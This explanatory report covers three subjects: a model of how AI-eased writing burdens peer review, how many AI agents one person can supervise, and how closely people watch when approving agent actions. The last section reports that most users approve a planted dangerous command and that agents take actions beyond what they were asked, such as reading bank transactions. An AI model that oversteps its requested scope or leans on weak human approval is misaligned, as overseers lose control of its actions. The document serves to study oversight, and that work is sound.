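Total reviewing has held roughly steady despite these figures, because the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period. If it exactly doubled, people accepted about 2% more invitations in total than in 2018. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average person in it agreed to about a third fewer reviews. Meanwhile, the number of papers needing review has grown.

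Reviewers were also getting harder to find long before ChatGPT. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Neyazi, reporting on a meeting of journal editors, says one lasting cause is that universities give reviewing little weight when they decide on promotions.

Editors, like reviewers, lose time. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, counts 407 days of waiting for people who decline or never answer for every 100 invitations. That is about 18 days for each reviewer secured, though editors who invite several people at once wait less. Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot* describes a survey of 139 Australian editors, some of whom had sent 30 or more invitations to find two reviewers. Yet Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (2025) found that the time from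 submission to acceptance fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018.

### Achim's model

Most models of overloaded peer review start from the number of submissions, but Achim holds that number fixed and models what happens when each paper becomes easier to write.

Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope, aiming to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the available hours. Before AI, the editor could infer something about quality from scope, because ambitious papers took so much effort to write that only researchers with strong work found them worthwhile.

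Suppose a weak researcher needs 10 days to write a modest paper and 40 to write an ambitious one. Ambitious papers receive deeper review, which this researcher would work up to 25 extra days to get. Imitating a strong researcher by writing the ambitious paper takes 30 extra days, so the weak researcher writes the modest one. If AI halves all writing times, the ambitious paper takes only 15 extra days, and imitation becomes worthwhile.

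The editor can respond by demanding papers of larger scope. If writing time is proportional to scope, an ambitious paper would have to be 1.5 times its original size for imitation to take 25 days. If AI made writing ten times as fast, the paper would have to be 6.5 times its original size. Reviewers have to check the extra material. Achim proves that keeping the same gap in rewards between strong and weak papers eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed budget can supply.

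Otherwise, the editor has to make imitation less rewarding by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny and modest papers more. Suppose another hour of review would establish three units of knowledge if spent on a strong paper and one if spent on a weak paper. An editor who could see quality would move hours to the strong paper until an extra hour was equally useful on either. An editor who can't see quality deliberately stops short of that point, because better review for ambitious papers would attract more imitators. In one of Achim's worked examples, the editor first demands ever larger papers from strong researchers, then narrows the difference and finally treats everyone alike.

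Reviewers then respond to the worse use of their time. In the model they give hours until the personal cost of one more equals the value they place on what an average hour achieves:

marginal cost of an hour = φ × V / T

Here V is total verified knowledge, T is total reviewing time, and φ is the weight reviewers put on contributing to science. Suppose quadrupling T doubles V, and the burden of each additional hour of reviewing rises in proportion to T. If poorer screening cuts the knowledge gained from any given number of hours by 10%, reviewers supply about 7% fewer hours and verified knowledge falls by about 13%.

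Achim's main theorem is that, beyond some level of writing technology, making papers even easier to write can't raise either reviewing time or verified knowledge and may lower both, even under the best possible editorial policy. If strong and weak papers are best reviewed in different ways, the editor keeps treating them differently and the decline can continue indefinitely. Any decline stops if the editor ends up treating all papers alike. Below that level of technology, making papers easier to write may help, because more research becomes worth writing up.

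### What the result depends on

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Any given paper eventually costs almost nothing to write, while reviewing it costs as much human time as before.
- Checking a paper takes more and more time, without limit, as its scope or the depth of review grows.
- An hour of review establishes more knowledge when the research is better.
- Researchers want reviewers to establish the value of their work, and weigh this against the cost of writing.
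- Reviewers commit their time before they know which papers they will get.

In this model, if the editor could observe quality, nobody could gain by imitating better work, so making papers easier to write would not reduce reviewing time or verified knowledge. The decline therefore happens because quality is hidden from the editor, and a shortage of reviewers makes it worse.

Society as a whole may still gain. Suppose the value of verified knowledge falls from 100 to 90, while the time spent writing falls from 40 to 15 and the time spent reviewing from 20 to 18, all measured in the same units. The net benefit, which is the value of the knowledge minus the time spent, rises from 40 to 57. This calculation leaves out any harm from wrong papers that readers believe, because the model treats unverified work as worthless rather than harmful.

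Real editors see much more than scope, and can partly judge quality from the authors' earlier work and the methods section. Real reviewers usually see a title and abstract before they accept or decline, so they can turn down weak papers individually instead of giving less time overall. Achim also doesn't estimate where the threshold lies. The ScholarOne figures are poor evidence that journals have crossed it, since the fall in acceptance rates began before language models and the total number of accepted invitations hasn't fallen.

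Volume can also cause a separate problem. Achim cites a model by Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers and make their decisions less accurate. Weak papers are then more likely to be accepted, which encourages authors to submit more of them. Both problems could occur together.

### Fees and quotas

A submission fee can replace the writing work that AI has removed, but only if it is higher for ambitious papers. In the earlier example, AI cut the extra work of imitation from 30 days to 15. A surcharge on ambitious papers equal to 10 days' work would bring the total back up to the equivalent of 25 days. Strong researchers would still pay, because deeper review is worth more to them. Achim shows that with two types of researcher, once writing takes little enough work, such fees can restore the result an editor would get by seeing quality directly.

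A flat submission fee adds the same amount to the cost of both kinds of paper, so it doesn't discourage imitation. It can discourage submissions that are unlikely to be accepted. According to a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6% charge for submission, and the median fee among those is $143. If publication is worth $5,000 to an author, submitting a paper with a 2% chance of acceptance has an expected value of $100, which is less than that fee, but a paper with a 10% chance is still worth submitting. A rich department can easily pay $143, but it is a serious expense for a researcher without a grant.

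The $100 charge at IJCAI-ECAI differs from both because it applies to papers whose authors have other submissions. Quotas, like the NIH limit on grant applications, also target the number of submissions per person. A quota at a single journal does little, because authors can send their other papers to thousands of other journals. Quotas are more effective at a large annual conference or a dominant funder, where people have few alternatives.

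Journals may not want to discourage authors from submitting. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up* (2025) criticizes the industry for still treating rising submissions as a sign of success, even though much of the recent growth has been in weak or flawed papers.

### Paying reviewers, or asking different ones

Experiments, including one with referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*, have found that reviewers respond to both money and social incentives. Achim models a market in which authors buy reviewing time. In this model, researchers with weak work have no reason to imitate strong work, because they would have to pay for all the reviewing it needs, and making papers easier to write never lowers the total benefit after costs. But journals, like employers, can't easily see how carefully someone has read, so paying per report rewards a superficial review as much as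 a thorough one, and would now also reward a review written by a chatbot.

Paying reviewers also requires funding. If a journal sends 1,000 papers to two reviewers each and pays $250 a report, it spends $500,000. It could cover this by charging $500 for every paper it sends to review. If it published a quarter of the papers and charged only for those, the fee would be $2,000, and it would not discourage authors from submitting papers they expected to be rejected.

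Editors could also make better use of existing goodwill. Silverchair found that invitations based on a relationship had the highest acceptance rate, ahead of invitations to reviewers found through databases and search tools. But people who know an editor may have been more willing to help anyway, so introducing editors to other reviewers wouldn't necessarily raise acceptance to the same rate. NISO reports that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States and Western Europe, and the number of reviews from Asia has grown quickly.

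### Better first screening

Editors are rejecting a larger share of papers without sending them to reviewers. According to Dahl, desk rejections at ScholarOne journals rose 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions rose 43%. The number of desk rejections per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49. This saves reviewers' time but takes up editors' time, which is scarcest at small journals, where submissions are growing fastest.

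In Achim's model, a better first look raises verified knowledge if it gives the editor information about quality that authors can't fake. It also brings back some reviewers, because they can expect better papers. References to nonexistent articles are a useful warning because software can find them easily. But authors can run the same software before submitting, and a paper with genuine references may still be worthless.

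*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, in which an AI assistant checked whether authors had followed the conference's checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications.

Rules about the type of paper are harder to evade. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere before it would post them. This requirement saves arXiv's moderators work, but only by relying on reviewers at journals and conferences.

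Springer Nature has built AI tools into its screening and employs 75 people on research integrity, one for every 41,000 manuscripts it received in 2025. With so few staff, it has to use software to select which papers they see.

### AI in the hands of reviewers

Silverchair reports that 53% of reviewers use AI for peer review, most of them without guidance from a publisher. According to Manusights (2026), an analysis of reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, classified 21% as entirely AI-generated, and the organisers responded by planning to require declarations of AI use. Manusights is a vendor's blog, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so the exact share is doubtful.

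Whether AI helps peer review depends on what it does. In Achim's model, a tool that lets reviewers examine a paper equally well in less time raises verified knowledge and encourages people to review more. But if a tool writes a plausible report on a paper nobody has read, it saves time only because the paper goes unexamined. Early studies found a 30% to 35% overlap between AI comments and human reviewers' comments, but overlap doesn't show whether either set was correct.

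You and colleagues argue that AI should test a paper's evidence, for instance by checking whether its code does what the text describes, and shouldn't try to predict the score a human would give. In their model, reviewers properly verify a share q of papers and judge the rest on appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Here r is the ratio of the variation in misleading appearances to the variation in true value. If r is 1 and reviewers verify every paper, the correlation is 1. If papers arrive four times as fast as reviewers can verify them, q is 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.80. With the same q, it falls to 0.55 in a mature field where real improvements are small and r is 4. An AI that only imitates human scores does not raise q.

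Authors can lose the incentive to work on the science sooner than these correlations suggest. Suppose an hour of work on the science adds at most 3 points to a paper's expected score, while an hour of polishing adds 5 points if nobody verifies the claims and nothing if somebody does. When reviewers verify half of all papers, polishing adds 2.5 points on average, so some work on the science still raises the score more than polishing would. When they verify a quarter, polishing adds 3.75 points, and an author who cares only about the score stops working on the science. You et al. regard this as the default outcome if reviewing capacity stays fixed, but many scientists also care about being right, and a reputation for unreliable work can last for decades.

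Most papers are harder for a machine to check than a formal mathematical proof, so journals might also save reviewers' time by requiring full peer review less often. In a reply to Dahl's article, one reader suggested light checks for most papers and intensive review only for results whose correctness matters most. Most researchers would then need another way to show universities that their work is good, because hiring and promotion still depend heavily on publication in peer-reviewed journals.

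## How many AI agents one person can supervise

Someone who runs several AI agents has to do more than review their finished work. They also have to give the agents tasks, answer their questions and notice when they get stuck, so the agents compete for that person's attention while the work is under way. Robotics researchers took up the same problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work, and it applies equally well to AI agents.

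### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can work before someone has to help it. This neglect time ends when the robot's performance drops below the minimum its operator will accept. The operator then needs some interaction time to get the robot going again. The formula is:

fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

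If an agent works well for 15 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention (its interaction time), the person can help five other agents during those 15 minutes. The fan-out, or number of agents the person can supervise, is therefore 6. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect time to study how operators could spend their free time on other robots or tasks. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured the fan-out and how long each robot stayed active, then used both to calculate the interaction time, which is hard to observe because much of it is thinking.

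A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. If the agent in the example took 30 minutes over the same work, the fan-out would rise from 6 to 11. But the person would still manage only 20 interventions an hour, so the 11 slower agents would finish as much work as the original six. If the agents instead worked twice as fast as in the example, the fan-out would fall to 3.5 and output would again stay the same. One person's output depends on how much work an agent completes for each minute of human attention.

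Extra robots may also have nothing useful to do. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and give the example of a search with two targets, where a third robot adds nothing.

### Waiting and regaining one's bearings

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time and that the person notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting for help:

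fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

A vehicle waits because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Before acting, the operator has to remember what the vehicle was doing and work out what has gone wrong, which Cummings and Mitchell count as part of interaction time. The table adds both delays to the earlier example, using invented but plausible lengths.

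| Assumption | Fan-out |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes unattended, 3 minutes per intervention | 6 |
| Plus 2 minutes to regain one's bearings | 4 |
| Plus 2.5 minutes of waiting | 3 |

To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Accounting for waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The 36% came from the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The researchers couldn't separately measure how long people took to reorient themselves. Only three people used each version of the display, so the percentages are uncertain.

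One aid that warned drone operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule backfired, because the operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Cummings and Mitchell's formula counts the time a drone spends waiting as operator time, even though the operator may be helping another drone during that wait. A standard queueing calculation counts the two separately. The next table again uses 15 minutes unattended and 3 minutes per intervention, but both times now vary randomly around those averages, so several agents sometimes need help at once.

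| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help (minutes) | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 81% | 4.3 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 93% | 7.8 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 12.6 | 19.6 |

Going from six agents to ten increases the number of agents by two thirds but completed interventions by only about a fifth, because the extra agents spend most of their time in the queue. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit this person to four agents, or five at most.

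People also misjudge how long an agent can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common models for predicting how many robots a person can handle, called fan-out models, gave estimates that were too high. The paper attributes the error to the gap between those two times.

Checking too often or too rarely reduces the number of agents a person can keep working. Someone who checks every 5 minutes on agents that can work alone for 15 minutes has time for only 2.7 of them. Someone who has six such agents and leaves each alone for 25 minutes keeps an average of only 3.2 working, compared with five under perfect timing, because each agent sits stuck for 10 minutes before the next check.

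### When longer runs help

AI companies often advertise how long their agents can work without help. Under the fan-out formula, longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if the human time each run needs grows more slowly than the run's length. The table extends the 15-minute run to four hours, 16 times as long.

| Human time per run | Minutes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3 | 81 |
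| Rises fourfold | 12 | 21 |
| Rises 16-fold | 48 | 6 |
| Rises 32-fold | 96 | 3.5 |

If supervisors have to read everything an agent writes, their reading time grows at least as fast as the output, and agents already write several times as fast as people read. The time they spend may hardly grow at all if existing tests can check the final result, such as a translated program.

Fully reviewing one agent's work can leave a person almost no time to supervise a second. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, the AI took 4.5 minutes to draft and the expert took 109 minutes to review, so a single agent would keep an expert busy 96% of the time. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is therefore 1.04.

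Time spent writing instructions counts as human time too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can act alone for a long time, but only after its operator has described the world and the goal in formal logic. Writing that description could take more time than the robot's independence saves. If someone spends two hours specifying a task and an hour checking the result, and the agent runs for 24 hours in between, the fan-out is 9. That is only three more than with the 15-minute runs, though each run may accomplish far more.

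### A manager's span of control

Economists have a similar measure for managers, the span of control, which is the number of subordinates one manager can direct. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, set out a model that Garicano published in 2000, in which workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest up to a manager. Each worker meets one problem per period. The manager has no time left when:

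manager's time = helping time per question × share of problems passed up × number of subordinates

The next table applies this to agents that each meet one problem an hour and a supervisor who needs 15 minutes to deal with each question.

| Share of problems passed up | Agents per supervisor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 5% | 80 |

Halving the share of problems that agents pass up doubles the number of agents one person can supervise. This agrees with the fan-out formula. An agent that meets one problem an hour and passes up a fifth of them works for five hours between questions, which is 20 times the 15 minutes a person spends on each question. The formula gives 21 because it also counts the agent being helped.

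But as agents learn to handle the easier exceptions, the questions that still reach the supervisor will tend to be harder. The model leaves this out because it holds helping time constant. If the share passed up fell from 20% to 5% and helping time stayed at 15 minutes, the span would grow from 20 agents to 80. If helping time also rose to 45 minutes, the span would grow to only about 27.

### Agents that don't know when to ask

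Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that workers always recognise a problem they can't solve. AI agents often don't, and the span then becomes misleading.

If agents each handle one problem an hour, can't solve 20% of them, and recognise only half of the ones they can't solve, they refer 10% to their supervisor. A person who can answer four questions an hour therefore seems able to supervise 40 agents, but those agents also return four other unsolved problems every hour as finished work.

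To catch errors the agents didn't ask about, the supervisor has to check the 90% of work that came without a question. If each check takes 5 minutes, that adds an average of 4.5 minutes per problem. The supervisor also spends an average of 1.5 minutes per problem dealing with questions and another 1.5 minutes repairing the errors that the checks uncover. The total is 7.5 minutes per problem, so one person can supervise at most eight agents. If agents of the same ability always knew when to ask, one person could supervise 20.

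Asking too often also wastes the supervisor's time. If the agents passed up every problem they couldn't solve and an equal number that they could, they would pass up 40% of problems, and one person could supervise 10 agents. An agent that judges its own limits better can therefore save more human time than one that solves a few more problems.

### When the agents know more than the supervisor

In his 2025 chapter on superabundant AI, Garicano extends this kind of model to an economy with more AI than problems to solve. If the AI can work without human input, the only people who keep their jobs are those who can solve problems it can't, and they work on those problems. The number of such people falls as the AI improves.

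By the same reasoning, a supervisor's span can widen while the supervisor becomes less useful. Say the AI solves 90% of problems and the supervisor could solve 95%, including all the ones the AI can. The supervisor can then answer half the AI's questions. If each question takes 15 minutes, whether or not the supervisor can answer it, the supervisor can oversee 40 agents and solves two problems per hour. If the AI improves to 94%, the span rises to 67 agents, but the supervisor can answer only one question in six and solves one problem every hour and a half.

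This result is more pessimistic than it needs to be because of the assumption that the supervisor knows everything the AI knows. People and AI systems often fail on different problems, so a person who does worse overall can still help with some of the problems the AI gets wrong. A programmer may also know what a customer wants, which the agent couldn't work out from coding skill alone.

The number of agents one person can supervise stays small when every job needs a human act, such as a legally required signature. If each hour-long job needs 15 minutes from a person, one person can supervise four agents, no matter how rarely the agents need help with the work itself. In Garicano's model, wages become more equal in this case, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone works with highly capable AI.

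### What people manage in practice

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four sessions, and eight usually ran three. The most that each person had run at once on their own machine ranged from three to eight. One also used a cloud service to hand out small, separate jobs to 20 sessions.

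These users spent about 45% of their coding time running several sessions at once and 49% running only one. They usually opened another session because they were waiting for the first. One user who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others found agents that had been stuck for some time because nobody had answered their questions.

Supervising three agents is demanding because they work quickly. Requests in Zhu and colleagues' logs took an average of 4.3 minutes, so someone who kept three agents working without a pause would have just over two minutes to read each result, judge it and write the next instruction. In practice, people can let agents wait.

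The work also has to split into separate pieces. Eleven of the 14 divided their code or tasks so that agents wouldn't interfere with one another. One found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have. This is a software version of Olsen and Goodrich's task saturation, except that an extra agent can slow the work down rather than just sit idle.

Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run together and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need help. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents, had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. Half used the tool first.

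| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%, and the peak number of agents rose by about one. People felt slightly more in control, but the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They reported little change in how well their interventions redirected an agent. Nine of the 16 found the output equally easy to verify with and without the tool, and some said they thought less hard about the code when the dashboard kept track of it for them.

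The 63% gain leaves out much of the work of supervision, because nobody had to review or merge the code. At the average rates, a task took 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If each task had also needed five minutes of review, the totals would have been 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain would have shrunk to about 20%.

The experiment also couldn't show the maximum number of agents a person can handle. Two of the six tasks changed the same file and another two had to happen in order, so only four could sensibly run at once. The average peak of 3.25 was close to that limit. Part of the benefit may have come from learning to plan, since six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it.

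### Where the supervisor's time goes

The robot formulas combine everything the supervisor does into one interaction time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) separates the supervisor's work into seven activities. The researchers identified them by watching 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asking them to draw how they supervised. They then looked for the same activities in developers' discussions on Reddit. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 remarks, divided as follows.

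| Activity | What the developer does | Share of remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Checks the finished work | 33% |
| Update assets | Improves instructions, tests or notes for later tasks | 21% |
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and what counts as done | 18% |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | 11% |
| Wait | Leaves the agent alone and does something else | 7% |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | 7% |
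| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | 4% |

These are shares of remarks, not hours. People may write more about work that annoys them, and the researchers chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision. Still, few remarks concern watching agents work, which suggests that monitoring tools address only a small part of what developers find worth discussing.

Developers in the Reddit threads said that careful planning reduced later correction and let them leave agents alone for longer, in one case "for days without interruption". Without a careful plan, long runs can create extra work. One developer described an agent that kept building on its own earlier assumptions, so each correction took it further from the original task. In that situation, the human time needed could grow faster than the length of the run.

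Waiting for an agent lets a person supervise more agents only if they spend that time on the others. One of the 19 people planned the next task while an agent worked, but another said, "I just watch YouTube." Watching YouTube may be sensible, since someone who fills every wait with another agent loses that time to rest.

The more agents developers run, the more reason they have to replace repeated corrections with reusable instructions and automatic checks, because they sooner recover the time they spend writing them. If a check takes 30 minutes to write and saves two minutes of correction on each task, the developer recovers that time after 15 tasks. That takes 15 hours with one agent that finishes a task an hour, and an hour and a half with ten.

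### Fleets of hundreds of agents

Some companies describe fleets of agents far larger than the three sessions typical at Microsoft Research. Long and colleagues cite a claim by Cursor, which sells AI coding software, that one engineer with a fleet took over a migration that would otherwise have lasted 18 months. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

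Nobody can supervise 950 agents individually. A person who stayed awake for all 21 hours of the search would have had 80 seconds for each agent. If each intervention took three minutes, each of the 950 agents would have to work alone for more than 47 hours between interventions, over twice the length of the search.

But agents that share one job don't all need individual attention. The human time a fleet takes is roughly:

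total human time = preparation + (number of agents × time per agent) + time to check the results

If people spend 10 hours preparing and a minute on each of 950 agents, those two parts of the work take about 26 hours. At 15 minutes per agent, the total is nearly 250 hours. If a program distributes the work and restarts agents that fail, the time per agent can be close to zero, and people could add another thousand agents with little extra time. Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun worked this way, with a single guide for all the files.

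Checking time depends on how many results reach a person, and so on how well the system filters them. If each of the 950 agents reports ten candidates and a biologist needs five minutes for a first look at each candidate, the first look takes almost 800 hours in total. If the agents instead compare findings and pass on only the best 20, it takes less than two hours, but the biologist has to trust the filter not to discard something important.

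CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. A few minutes of advice on where to look could matter more to a search like this than thousands of hours of agents' work, but would add little to a count of human time. To judge how much human effort a fleet of agents saves, outsiders would need to know how many hours people spent, what they told the agents at the start, and how they chose among the results.

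## How well people watch when they approve and monitor

People can look at a screen for an hour and take in very little of what it shows. Psychologists studied this problem decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. Yet estimates of how many agents one person can supervise treat an hour of supervision as an hour of attention.

### Why attention slips

During the Second World War, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. His results, published in 1948, showed that they noticed about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour but fewer than 75% in the second.

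*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking. The remedy depends on the cause, since rewarding people for reporting signals might help a reluctant reviewer but not one who is daydreaming.

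Reliable machines make people watch less closely, which psychologists call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When people only had to watch the gauges, they were good at catching the failures in both conditions.

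Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for someone running several agents. They also found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't cure it. Complacency means checking less than the risk warrants, so it doesn't include a busy reviewer who has good reason to skip a low-risk draft. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

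Frequent warnings lead to a different problem, alarm fatigue. Hospital software warns doctors about possible drug interactions and allergies, and doctors override 49% to 96% of these alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. That study followed 112 primary-care clinicians and found that each additional reminder in the same appointment made them about 30% less likely to accept one. It found no sign that they gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. By contrast, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that clinicians develop over time because of false alarms.

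Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100% across 23 studies.

### When faults are rare

Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each of 1,000 AI-written reports, or 50 hours in total. The table uses invented figures for the share of faults the reviewer catches, and that share falls as faults become rarer.

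| Reports with a fault | Share of faults caught | Faults that get through | Hours of review per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 2 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.5 | 100 |

In the last row, one report in 2,000 still goes out with a fault, and the reviewer spends all but three minutes of the 50 hours on sound reports. Better AI has made the reports safer overall, but the review now adds very little. It is worth doing only if missing a fault is worse than losing 100 hours of work.

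False alarms make this worse. With one fault in 1,000 reports, a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones raises about 20 false alarms for every real fault caught. Colleagues who have to follow up on these alarms may start to ignore them.

There is some evidence that people report rare signals less readily. In one experiment Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. Researchers varied how often it appeared, from 2% to 36% of the time. When the larger disk was more common, people correctly reported it more often but also gave more false alarms.

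A team can make faults less rare by planting some. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. Planting 20 faults among 1,000 reports would add an hour of review, but the reviewer would see about 21 faults instead of one and could get feedback on each planted one. The team would also learn what share of the planted faults the reviewer catches, though this is a useful guide to performance on real faults only if the planted ones resemble them.

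### Approving what agents do

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and users can face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

If 999 in 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but this comparison isn't conclusive either, because people can reject a plan when they would just prefer a different approach.

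Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

At the average rate, someone who gets 100 approval requests a day, one in 1,000 of them dangerous, would approve a dangerous command about once every 12 working days. If the agent never asked for approval, it would run one every ten working days.

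The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline during sessions, since people who approve quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces most of these requests with automatic checks.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that they have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.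 That may be a better use of attention, but it works only if they notice the problem before the agent does something irreversible.

People who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

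The developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers were self-reported, and the volunteers weren't a representative sample of developers.

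In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found through interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that scrutiny depended on trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. They warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only show that someone is tired of being asked.

Some requests don't give people enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script can look routine, but the script may contain many other commands.

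Clear descriptions don't fully solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The interface described every action in plain language. People who had to approve each action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Most of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they allowed 32%. About a third of the group let the assistant read their bank transactions.

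Yan asked another group to set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 81% of these rules, they told the assistant to ask each time. They received about 11 approval requests, compared with 18 in the first group, but when the assistant asked to do something they hadn't requested, they approved it 67% of the time. Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee more careful decisions, though the groups were small and Yan assigned some later recruits to the second group without randomising.

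### Checking ordinary answers

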